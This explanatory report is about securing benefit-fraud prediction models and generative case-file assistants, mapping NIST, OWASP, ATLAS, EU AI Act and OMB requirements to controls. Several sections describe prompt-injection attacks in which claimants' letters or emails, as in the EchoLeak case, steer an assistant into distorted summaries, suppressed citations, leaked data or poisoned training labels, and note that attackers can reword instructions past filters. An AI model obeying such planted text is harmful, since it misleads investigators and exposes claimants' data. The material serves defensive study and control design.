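Linking a predictive model to a generative system creates a new way to poison the predictive model's training data. Outsiders normally can't set a training label, but a claimant whose letter distorts the generated summary of the case file can in effect set one if the investigator relies on that summary.

In the forum example, 40 fraudsters escaped detection because inserted text misled the investigators. If 30 of them shared a profile that few other people had, their false labels could distort the model's score for that profile as much as if an insider had changed 30 labels in the training table. When investigators use a generative assistant, a group could cause this distortion through documents sent by post, and also collect $90,000.

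The agency can detect this if some decisions don't depend on summaries. It already has colleagues re-examine 400 cleared claims each year. If those colleagues read the original documents instead of the summary, the sample has about a 98% chance of including at least one of the 40. Investigators should also carry out the 1,000 random checks without the assistant, so that summaries can't influence those labels. This takes more time, but it preserves the only data that can show whether summaries are changing outcomes.

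If a generative model's prompt includes a claim's risk score or the word "suspected", the model may emphasise whatever looks suspicious and leave out innocent explanations. The phrase "build a case" in an agent's instructions could have the same effect. A neutral request for the facts on both sides, without the score, avoids giving the model a conclusion to support. It also keeps the investigator's judgement more independent of the model that flagged the claim.

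A generative system can be a fairly safe source of data for a predictive one if its output is narrow enough. Suppose a model reads pay slips and passes on only a monthly wage between $0 and $20,000. An instruction inserted in a pay slip could make the model report $900 instead of $1,900, but the claimant could get the same result by forging the slip. Comparing the reported wage with tax records catches both kinds of fraud.

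### Comparing the controls

| Control | Works mainly against | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating untrusted text | Injected instructions | Injections that the model follows despite the markings | Development work, some lost context |
| Narrow permissions | Leaks and unwanted actions | False summaries of the open case | The system can't compare cases |
| Structured outputs | Hidden messages, links and instructions | False values of the right type | Unusual explanations don't fit |
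| Links to source passages | Invented content | Omissions and forged documents | Staff time to open the links |
| Human approval | Wrong payments, letters and closures | Errors the summary conceals, and leaks before approval | Staff time and delay |

**Separating untrusted text** usually means marking where a letter starts and ends, and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. David C is more cautious, arguing that marking makes an attack harder but does not create a real boundary, because the model still reads the marks and the letter as one text. His argument seems stronger where tags are the only separation. Splitting the work between two components, as described for the taxpayer's reply, does create a boundary because software enforces it.

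Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weaker still, because attackers can reword their instructions to avoid them. Copilot's classifier was more advanced than a list of phrases, and the researchers still got past it. An agency can use a filter to block and count crude attempts, but it should distrust any supplier who claims to have stopped prompt injection.

Narrow permissions are probably the most valuable control, because they limit the damage even when an attack on the model fully succeeds. They can't ensure that the model summarizes the case in front of it accurately, because a claimant's letter can distort the summary of their own case even if the model can't open anyone else's file.

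**Structured outputs** restrict the model's answer to fixed fields, such as wage, employer and date, and software rejects everything else. This would block a link like the one in EchoLeak, if no field accepts free text. But if a claimant writes that a deposit was a gift for a funeral, there may be no field for that explanation. The form therefore needs a box that refers the investigator to the original page, without a generated description.

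**Links to source passages** let an investigator check a statement in seconds, and the six agencies recommend that agents provide them. Ordinary software can also confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the file. The links shouldn't come from the model alone. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email kept Copilot from citing it as a source. The search software should produce its own list of every document it supplied to the model and mark the pages that the summary never cites. If a taxpayer sends 12 pages and the summary cites seven, the investigator knows which five to read first.

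**Human approval** works best just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment. The system's designers should decide which actions need it, as the May 2026 guidance advises, because a manipulated agent might not request it. Approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared on screen. The Home Office relies heavily on human involvement. In April 2026, a minister described its summary tool as an aid that can't decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). That limits what the tool can do alone, but an official may read only the summary, perhaps because of a heavy workload, and would then miss anything it leaves out.

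The example agency could reasonably start by restricting the search to the open case and removing all sending tools, then add source links and structured fields. Marking the untrusted text is easy enough to add at any time, but the agency shouldn't rely on it when deciding how much access to grant.

### Where each kind of system is the lesser risk

Generative systems are safest when they search published guidance. The Home Office's country-information tool needs no private records, and asylum applicants don't write the documents it searches. Even a fully manipulated answer could reveal little, although it might still mislead a caseworker. Staff should still keep names and case details out of their searches. The search tool is available to all asylum decision-makers, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, while the minister who gave the error rates said the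 summary tool was not yet in operation.

Drafting can also be a modest risk when the author checks the result against material they already know. PYMNTS reports that IRS revenue agents can use generative AI for first drafts of document requests and audit reports, which they review and finalise. An agent who has spent weeks on an audit is well placed to spot a false statement in the draft, unlike an employee who receives a summary of an unfamiliar case.

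Predictive models are the better choice for selecting and sorting cases. Their answers don't vary from one run to the next, so an agency can recompute a disputed result. But a poisoned predictive model could affect far more people, because the example agency's model scores 100,000 claims, while the assistant would read only 6,000 files. A wrong score also has no source passage that an investigator could check.

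The IRS plans to use AI to route scanned mail from taxpayers, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The tool could make each routing decision itself or produce dictionaries of routing rules. The second option is safer if staff review the rules and ordinary software applies them, because the letters then never reach a model that might follow instructions written in them. For the same reason, a cautious version of the IRS fraud pilot would have the software sort a taxpayer's pages and mark every date and amount, while the employee reads the taxpayer's own words.

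## Selecting security controls

The example agency now has more possible protections than it can pay for, and it needs to check that it hasn't missed an obvious one. US federal agencies check against a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53. It lists around a thousand safeguards, which NIST calls controls, from locks on server rooms to rules for deleting old accounts.

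Each control has a code. AC-06, for example, is the sixth control in the access-control family and requires least privilege. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which makes a basic control stricter or more specific. SI-04 requires an agency to monitor its systems, and SI-04(02) adds automated tools that analyse events almost as they happen. NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, so an agency has to work out what each one means for a fraud model.

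### From impact level to evidence

An agency first rates separately the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. Limited harm counts as low impact, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. The example agency might choose moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and low for availability because investigators could manage without scores for a few days. Its fraud model would then be a moderate-impact system. An agency that holds the address of a refugee whose former government is looking for them should probably choose high, because a leak could lead to the refugee's death.

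The impact level determines the baseline, the standard set of controls the agency starts from. Ross and Pillitteri describe three security baselines, one for each impact level, and a privacy baseline that applies to every system. None is specific to machine learning. According to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, NIST last updated the catalogue in August 2025, mainly to improve how organisations develop and update software, and left the baselines unchanged.

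The agency then tailors the baseline to its own system. It can drop a control for equipment it doesn't have, add one from elsewhere in the catalogue, or fill in a value that NIST left open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay is a ready-made set of such changes for one kind of system, so that agencies don't each have to work out the same adjustments. NIST doesn't require anyone to use its AI overlays.

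Finally, the agency has to show that each control works. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, describes how assessors can check this by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. For AC-06, a recent log entry showing that the software blocked a caseworker from changing the threshold is better evidence than a written policy against such changes, which shows only what the agency intended.

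### NIST's outline for predictive models

The overlay most relevant to a fraud model exists only as a 12-page outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which NIST prepared for a workshop in January 2026. NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and then adapts the selected controls to particular uses of AI.

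NIST assumes that the organisation runs a moderate-impact system and has already applied the moderate baseline. It asked reviewers whether this was sensible. An agency with a high-impact system would have to start from the high baseline and check which of the overlay's additions it still needs.

The outline divides a model's life into training, deployment and maintenance. At the example agency, these are the yearly retraining, the nightly scoring of new claims, and the monitoring and updates in between. NIST provides guidance for 11 controls and lists 48 more without guidance. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, so the overlay only explains how to apply them to a model. The overlay adds the other six to the baseline.

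Each of the 11 also has one or more codes for attacks in the taxonomy, but an agency shouldn't choose controls by code alone. NIST's guidance on real-time monitoring mentions poisoning and evasion, but its only code is for model extraction. None of the 11 has the codes for backdoors or for clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker uses only correctly labelled data to teach the model something false. The group that recruits 700 honest claimants to lower the score of one profile would be carrying out a clean-label attack. NIST says the selection is incomplete, so this gap may be in the outline but not in the eventual overlay.

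### Eight controls in benefits terms

AC-06, least privilege, applies to software as well as staff. NIST suggests giving training programs, scoring services and monitoring tools separate identities, each with access only to the data and models it needs. At the example agency, the nightly scoring program could read claims and write scores but could not edit the training table or replace the model. If it shared an account with the training program, an intruder who took over the scoring program could also corrupt next year's model.

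CM-04 requires an impact analysis before a change. NIST applies this to the model's software libraries and data feeds as well as the model itself, because a minor change in any of them can alter the scores. Suppose a library update changes how the model treats missing savings, so that 300 of the 5,000 flagged claims drop off the list and 300 others replace them. If 20% of the dropped claims are fraudulent but only 5% of the replacements are, the agency misses 45 more frauds a year, worth $135,000. The agency could detect the swap before installing the update by running the model with both versions of the library on last year's claims. Investigators have already examined the dropped claims but few of the replacements, so the agency would need to investigate a sample of the replacements to know whether the update would catch less fraud.

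SA-11(02) calls for developers to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities, and NIST wants them to keep this work up to date until the model is in use. NIST assumes the methods will be the same whether the agency or a vendor builds the model. But a vendor may know the algorithm well without knowing that investigators' results become labels, or that a caseworker can overwrite an address. The agency should therefore give the vendor its map of inputs and people, and ask for a new analysis whenever it adds a data feed or lets a generative assistant write case notes.

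Quality metrics, SA-15(01), set a minimum standard that NIST expects a model to meet before an organisation deploys it. NIST suggests that the metrics include resilience against known types of attack. The example agency might require a new model to flag at least 900 of last year's 1,000 confirmed frauds, and at least 80 of 100 invented claims that understate earnings. It should fix these numbers before training starts, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to lower them.

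SC-07(10) concerns exfiltration, the removal of data without permission. NIST recommends testing for it at a frequency based on how sensitive the data is. A tester could, for example, try to email a file of 1,000 invented claimant records to an outside address. NIST applies this control only to deployment and maintenance, reasoning that a leak may do less damage during development and training. A benefits agency should instead apply it at every stage, because its training table is one of its most sensitive files. Rotterdam's leak consisted of training records.

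An exfiltration filter might also have missed Rotterdam's file, because an authorised employee sent it deliberately and it looked like a set of charts. AC-22, one of the controls NIST lists without guidance, fits this case better. It requires a trained person to review material before an organisation publishes it, and an agency can easily extend this review to files it releases on request.

SI-04(02), automated monitoring, works best against behaviour that no honest user would show. If an employee's account scores the same claim 40 times with slightly different incomes, software can alert a supervisor within minutes. A single applicant who understates their wage sends one claim, in which monitoring can't detect anything unusual. The fraud group that files 100 trial claims adds only about 1% to a month's 8,300, so the agency would have to look for shared devices or bank accounts to detect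 it.

NIST gives no guidance yet for SI-10, input validation. The basic control checks that a value has the right type and lies within an allowed range. Its enhancement, SI-10(03), requires a system to respond predictably to invalid input. When the example agency's bank feed failed, the software entered zero for everyone's savings. Under SI-10(03), it would have stopped scoring and alerted someone.

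Range checks cannot catch a plausible lie, such as reporting a monthly wage of $900 instead of $1,900. SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, offers more protection if the agency interprets it to mean taking wages from the tax office whenever it can.

The supply-chain control SR-04, provenance, requires a record of where a system's parts and data came from. It isn't in the moderate baseline, so an agency could meet every baseline requirement without keeping this record. NIST lists SR-04 for the overlay but hasn't explained how to apply it. A benefits agency should apply it to the labels in its training data as well as to its software.

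### Where the outline fits benefits badly

NIST wrote the outline around two uses of predictive AI. In one, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, and the organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. Neither use covers fraud detection or eligibility for benefits.

The maintenance example is the less useful of the two. Sensor data isn't designed to deceive the model, and a machine that the model wrongly judges healthy will eventually break down, which reveals the error. A fraudulent claim that the model misses looks like an honest claim that the agency paid. Quality metrics that work for pumps can therefore give excellent scores to a fraud model that misses half of all fraud.

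Recruitment is much closer to benefits claims. Applicants write the input and want a particular result, and the employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, just as the agency rarely learns whether an unflagged claim was true. But an employer loses little by turning down a doubtful CV, while a benefits agency can't refuse an entitled person because their form looks odd. NIST also mentions credit decisions as an example of predictive AI. A use case built on those would have been more helpful, since lenders deal with falsely stated incomes and with payments they can't easily recover.

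The outline's 59 controls do not include AC-05, separation of duties, or AU-09, which protects logs from the people they record. Both are in the moderate baseline, so an agency that follows NIST's assumptions will have them in some form. But the agency will have to work out for itself that the person who investigates a claim shouldn't be able to edit the training table. It will also have to add random checks itself, because the outline has no equivalent.

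### Late drafts and a new name

NIST hoped to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the date to the third quarter, ending in June 2026, and promised two drafts by then: a general volume on method and the predictive overlay. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of early December 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the outline and a concept paper from August 2025 but no draft overlay. The page had no outline for the companion overlay for generative systems.

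The title of NIST's project page changed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS, but NIST didn't alter earlier documents, so finding all the material requires searching under both names. The new name doesn't narrow the project's scope, and NIST still plans an overlay for predictive models, which would cover even a modest fraud model built from decision trees.

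The attack codes may also change. In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index. The January outline uses codes from the 2025 edition, so an agency that copies these codes into its own documents should note the edition.

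Guidance on what to do after an attack is also unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update the main incident-response guide for AI and to examine how logging should change.

An agency that must secure a fraud model this year shouldn't wait for the official overlay. The agency can apply the existing baseline, use the outline as a list of questions, and write its own short overlay. Most of that work will remain useful when the official version appears, because the underlying controls already exist.

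### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second AI security project, which is easy to confuse with the overlays. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) starts from the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that a good security programme should achieve. One result is that access rights follow least privilege and separation of duties, and SP 800-53 contains controls for achieving this, such as AC-06 and AC-05. Senior managers can use the profile to decide which results they want, and technical staff can then choose controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to achieve them.

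The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. For a fraud model, the security of the system itself matters most, while an agency that expects software-generated payslips most needs the part on attackers. Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI, but their examples include prediction systems, decision trees and human-written rules as well as language models. The profile could therefore cover even the spreadsheet scorecard that Dutch municipalities used.

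The December 2025 draft gave each result a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and some readers found the ratings unclear, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). Some took "foundational" to mean the most important level, although it was the least urgent. By April 2026, NIST preferred to drop the ratings, arguing that priorities differ too much between sectors and could soon be out of date.

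The document gives no official order for adopting controls. That is probably right for guidance aimed at restaurants, power grids and insurers alike, but it means a small agency will have to rely on its own ranking of risks.

NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used where AI seemed to make no difference. For example, encrypting a stored model is much like encrypting any other file. Some commenters worried that the phrase could hide differences, such as prompt attacks on language models. NIST would instead state only that it identified no AI-specific considerations, which better reflects the limits of its search.

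NIST planned to release a full public draft in 2026. In mid-November, its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later version.

### ATLAS, OWASP and ISO

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a database of the steps attackers take against AI systems, with case studies. A security team can use it to plan a realistic attack exercise. ATLAS covers evasion, poisoning and extraction, and its cases include fraud against the face checks that ID.me ran for unemployment benefits. Most of the other cases involve malware detectors, image recognition or language models, so a team testing a benefits model has to adapt them.

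OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of major risks. Its machine-learning list, released as a draft in 2023, suits predictive models well. The "model skewing" entry describes someone who tampers with a lender's feedback data to make a loan more likely, which is similar to an investigator recording false labels. OWASP's list for language-model applications is newer and better known, and has prompt injection as its first entry. A developer can read either list in an afternoon, but neither assigns owners or explains how to prove that a control works.

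The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation governs AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. A certificate can reassure an agency that a supplier has working procedures, but it doesn't show who can change the threshold of a particular model. The Dutch auditors raised the same objection when organisations cited general IT policies. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to security threats against AI systems.

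| Framework | Main use | Predictive models | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 and overlays | Choosing and checking controls | Outline only | No outline yet |
| Cyber AI Profile | Setting goals for a security programme | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| MITRE ATLAS | Planning attack exercises | Yes, with few cases like benefits fraud | Yes, and growing |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Quick review of a predictive model | Yes, in draft | Only where the risks overlap |
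| OWASP language-model list | Quick review of an assistant | Barely | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Governing and certifying an organisation | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |

The example agency needs only two or three of these. SP 800-53 is the best choice for its main list of controls, because each control has a fixed code and a method of assessment. The agency can then use OWASP's machine-learning list to look for omissions and ATLAS to design an exercise. An agency outside the United States that already organises its security around ISO standards should keep them and borrow individual controls from NIST.

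### Controls for the fraud model

The agency's control table should fit on a page or two, or the people responsible won't read it. The first three rows below cover the risks that ranked highest on money and number of likely attackers. The fifth row needs no special technology but protects the labels that every later model depends on.

| Risk | Control | Owner | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
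| Applicants understate earnings | SI-10(05): take wages from the tax office | Head of claims | Monthly count of matched claims and resolved differences | Cash wages, employers who help |
| The savings feed fails or someone corrupts it | SI-10(03): stop scoring when values look wrong | Data-feed manager | Result of the last drill with an empty feed | Small changes to a few accounts |
| A group files claims under false identities | IA-12: identity proofing | Head of identity checks | Results for a set of test identities, appeals by rejected claimants | Real people who lie about themselves |
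| Staff change a score or the threshold | AC-06 and CM-05: limit who can make changes | Head of IT security | Failed attempt from a caseworker's account | Misuse of rights that staff need |
| An investigator clears fraudulent claims | AC-05: separate duties, with a second look at 400 cleared claims | Head of internal audit | Results of the second look | Collusion |
| False labels enter the training table | SR-04 and SI-07: record sources and sign the table | Data manager | Full history of 50 randomly chosen rows | Genuine claims filed to shift a score |
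| An update changes which claims the model flags | CM-04 and SA-15(01): compare versions before release | Senior official outside the model team | List of claims the versions treat differently | Faults in claims nobody investigated |
| Training records leak | SC-07(10) and AC-22: test for leaks and review releases | Privacy officer | Blocked attempt to send out invented records | Photographed screens, suppliers' copies |
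| Someone probes or copies the model | SI-04(02): automated alerts | Security monitoring team | Alert set off by a test account | Slow probing through real claims |

The agency has to find some of these controls outside the outline. Identity proofing and separation of duties come from the moderate baseline, and the second review of cleared claims comes from ordinary fraud management.

The agency should choose evidence that could show a control has failed. For access, that means trying to change the threshold rather than relying on an annual statement that "access is appropriate". Checking every row of the table once every three months, at half a day per row, would take 18 working days a year. The agency could check the slow-changing rows less often, but it should test the savings feed whenever the bank changes its file format.

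The last column is for the official who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Slow probing through real claims may be tolerable if random checks would eventually reveal it. An unexplained gap in the training table's history is harder to accept, because retraining could make the damage permanent.

### The case-file reader beside it

Suppose the example agency also introduces a generative assistant that summarises the files of flagged claims for investigators. Some of the fraud model's controls apply to the assistant unchanged. Others keep their codes but require different work, and the assistant also needs a few controls that the fraud model does not.

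| Control | Fraud model | Case-file reader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored records (SC-28) | Claims and training table | Case files and saved prompts | Carries over |
| Comparison with tax records (SI-10(05)) | Catches a false wage on a form | Catches the same wage in a forged letter | Carries over |
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Scoring program can't edit labels | Assistant can open only the current case and can't send messages | Changes |
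| Input validation (SI-10) | Range checks on every field | Range checks only on facts taken from a letter | Changes |
| Impact analysis (CM-04) | One run of each version on old claims | Repeated runs on test files, because answers vary | Changes |
| Provenance (SR-04) | Source of every label | Source and signature of every policy page | Changes |
| Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | Watch for exported tables | Also block links and other people's details in answers | Changes |
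| Monitoring (SI-04(02)) | Long series of similar queries | Failed attempts to use tools or open other files | Changes |
| Reading letters separately from acting on them | Not needed | A component without tools extracts the facts | New |
| List of pages the summary never cites | Not needed | Search software produces it for the investigator | New |
| Approval before a letter goes out or a case closes | Investigators already decide | Software waits for a named employee | New |

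"New" means new to this agency's table. SP 800-53 has general controls for isolating processes and filtering outputs, which partly cover the first new row and the work on links. It has no obvious control code for a list of uncited pages, so the agency should describe that control in its own words.

An agency can't simply copy the predictive outline to its assistant. For example, SI-03(08) covers the detection of unauthorised commands, and NIST suggests checking a predictive model's inputs for them much as software detects SQL injection. This is reasonable for a form that should contain an income and a date. But in a claimant's letter, "please disregard my earlier statement" may be an honest correction or part of an attack, and the language model can't use the channel to tell which, because it receives commands and other text through the same one.

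The two systems also need a shared change procedure, because new instructions for the assistant can affect the labels that train the next fraud model. An impact analysis of the assistant alone could show that shorter summaries are accurate and save time, but miss their effect on those labels. The fraud model's owner should therefore review every change to the assistant's instructions, and the training table should record which version of the assistant, if any, the investigator used for each case.

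## Meeting legal and policy requirements

The example agency chose the controls in its table to suit its own risks, but governments also set requirements. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act. US federal agencies follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their management. Britain has a voluntary code and a technical standard based on it. An agency needs to know whether each of these covers its system, what security it requires, when the requirements take effect, and who checks compliance.

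### Which systems the rules cover

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include stand-alone systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 5(a) of the annex, as reproduced by the legal site SpringLex, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other points cover policing uses, such as judging how reliable evidence is or how likely someone is to offend, and migration uses, such as examining asylum and visa applications. The Act bans systems that predict from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime.

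Point 5(a) doesn't mention benefit fraud, so it's unclear whether the example agency's model is high-risk. The agency could argue that the model only picks claims for investigation and doesn't evaluate eligibility. But point 5(b), on credit scores, explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and point 5(a) has no such exception. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) devote about six pages to point 5(a). According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and a final version will follow. An agency should check the final version, but it's safer to plan for high-risk status, since the model needs most of the same controls anyway.

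Under recital 59 of the Act, systems meant for tax and customs offices' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk policing systems. A model that picks tax returns for review may therefore not have to meet the high-risk duties, even if it works exactly like a benefits model that does. A tax office that also pays family benefits could have one model that is subject to these duties and another that is not.

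According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the classification under the draft guidelines stays the same even if an official makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a fraud model that scores claimants wouldn't qualify.

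In the United States, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers any type of model. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, detection of fraud against government services, face checks that control access to benefits, and risk assessments in policing and immigration. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

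M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. It would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS, a state system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

The British code is voluntary. The standard based on it, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), defines an AI system very broadly, as any engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. But the only technology mentioned in its scope is deep neural networks, "such as generative AI". A fraud model built from decision trees fits the definition, but its owner might not realise this from reading the scope.

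### When a simple formula escapes

Suppose two agencies use the same points system. A claim gets three points if the rent exceeds the declared income, two for a new bank account and one for a recent change of address. Both agencies investigate claims with four points or more. Statisticians at one agency calculated the points from past cases, while a committee at the other agreed on them.

M-25-21 covers the statisticians' formula but not the committee's. OMB excludes systems whose behaviour is defined entirely by human-written rules, but includes learned systems however simple they are. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a system must first be an AI system to be classified as high-risk. The EU AI Act's definition, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output. The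 committee's formula almost certainly doesn't meet that definition, and whether the statisticians' formula does could be disputed.

Both agencies face the same security risks. A clerk can change the cut-off from four to five, and a claimant who learns how points are assigned can avoid them. Colombia's poverty score was a fixed formula, and officials falsified the answers behind it on a large scale. Dutch auditors examined nine algorithms in 2022. Most were also simple rules, and six of the nine failed the audit. An agency that replaced its learned model with hand-written rules could therefore lose most of its legal duties on AI without becoming any more secure.

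Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this gap by covering rule-based systems as well as machine learning. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement. Departments must complete and publish an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review. An agency elsewhere can avoid the same gap by applying its AI security policy to every formula that affects who is paid or investigated.

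### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The example agency built its own model, so it would be both provider and user, and its instructions would need to include figures such as the model's 20% precision and 50% recall.

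The cybersecurity paragraph, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components used in training;
- evasion, through inputs designed to make the model err;
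- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The paragraph doesn't name prompt injection, but a letter containing hidden instructions would probably count as an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers insiders, because an investigator who clears a friend's claim is neither a third party nor, in the ordinary sense, unauthorised. An agency that read the paragraph narrowly could comply with it and still be vulnerable to the frauds its own staff are best placed to commit.

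The EU AI Act's separate duty of robustness covers errors and faults. A failed bank feed is a robustness problem, and if an attacker caused the failure, it's also a cybersecurity problem. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) conclude that both duties require resilience against disruptions to performance, but they also find shortcomings in the provisions. The Act sets no threshold for either duty, so a provider has to decide how much resilience is "appropriate" or follow a standard that specifies it.

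The European standards bodies are writing that standard, prEN 18282. Its draft lists the same attacks as Article 15 and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions, according to StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It covers only AI-specific security, not conventional cybersecurity, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Access rights are mostly conventional cybersecurity, so the standard may give the example agency little help with a caseworker who can change the threshold. The agency will still need a general catalogue such as SP 800-53.

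Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate duties. Under Article 55, those whose models pose a systemic risk must test them against attack and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. These duties apply to the company that develops a language model, and they don't protect a benefits agency's case files. A well-protected model can still follow an instruction in a claimant's letter if the agency's assistant gives it the letter and a tool for sending messages.

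### What the American memoranda require

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision access to a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback.

Several of these requirements concern security. Agencies must, where feasible, monitor for harm to the system's security as well as its performance. OMB also wants a fail-safe where practicable. At the example agency, this could be software that stops scoring when the savings feed is empty. OMB names deliberate evasion as a source of risk, but its definition of AI risk excludes the security and confidentiality of training data and inputs. Those remain under the general federal rules, including the authorisation every information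 system needs. Rules that predate the memorandum therefore require most of the security work for a federal fraud model.

Agencies must test even models they can't inspect. OMB allows them to send queries and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. Sending queries gives better evidence of security, because a vendor that runs the test itself can see which cases the agency is worried about. OMB also recommends contracts that preserve the agency's rights to its data and stop the vendor from training commercial products on it without permission. According to the law firm Hunton, a companion memorandum, M-25-22, contains instructions for agencies on buying AI.

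### What EN 304 223 adds

EN 304 223 is more specific about security than Article 15 or M-25-21. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the secure deletion of old models, and each has detailed provisions. In these provisions, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

Risk management must include threat modelling, which should cover poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (using a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about its training data). An AI system must have only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts. An agency must have a tested recovery plan and should be able to restore a known good state.

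One requirement is that non-public training data must stay only in the training and development environments. An agency would breach this, perhaps without knowing it, if it installed an R model that still contained its training table on a scoring server.

The standard is weaker on claimants. Its "end-users" are people who use a system, such as investigators, and its "affected entities" are people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Taken literally, these definitions exclude a claimant whose payment stops because of a score. This appears to be a drafting error, but it matters because the standard recommends helping both groups after a security incident. An agency that adopts the standard should explicitly include claimants in its incident plan.

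### From when

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The December 2027 deadline normally applies to benefits, policing and migration systems.

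The 2024 text of the EU AI Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. An agency that hopes to rely on this deadline should check the amended text, and should not assume that a model it retrains every year will still count as an older system.

The postponement gives the standards bodies time to finish. The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. Under an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards, the bodies can skip the final vote if an enquiry goes well. Comments are then held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the bodies use that procedure here, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already reported. Following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission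 publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI, so the deadline passed in April 2026. The test for high-impact AI was still in use that August, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal staffing, applied it to hiring.

The executive order of 29 September 2026, which introduced the term "Super Intelligence", did not change agencies' existing duties. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, agencies don't have to reissue older documents, and the new term covers the same technologies for now. M-25-21 therefore still applies to a simple fraud-detection model.

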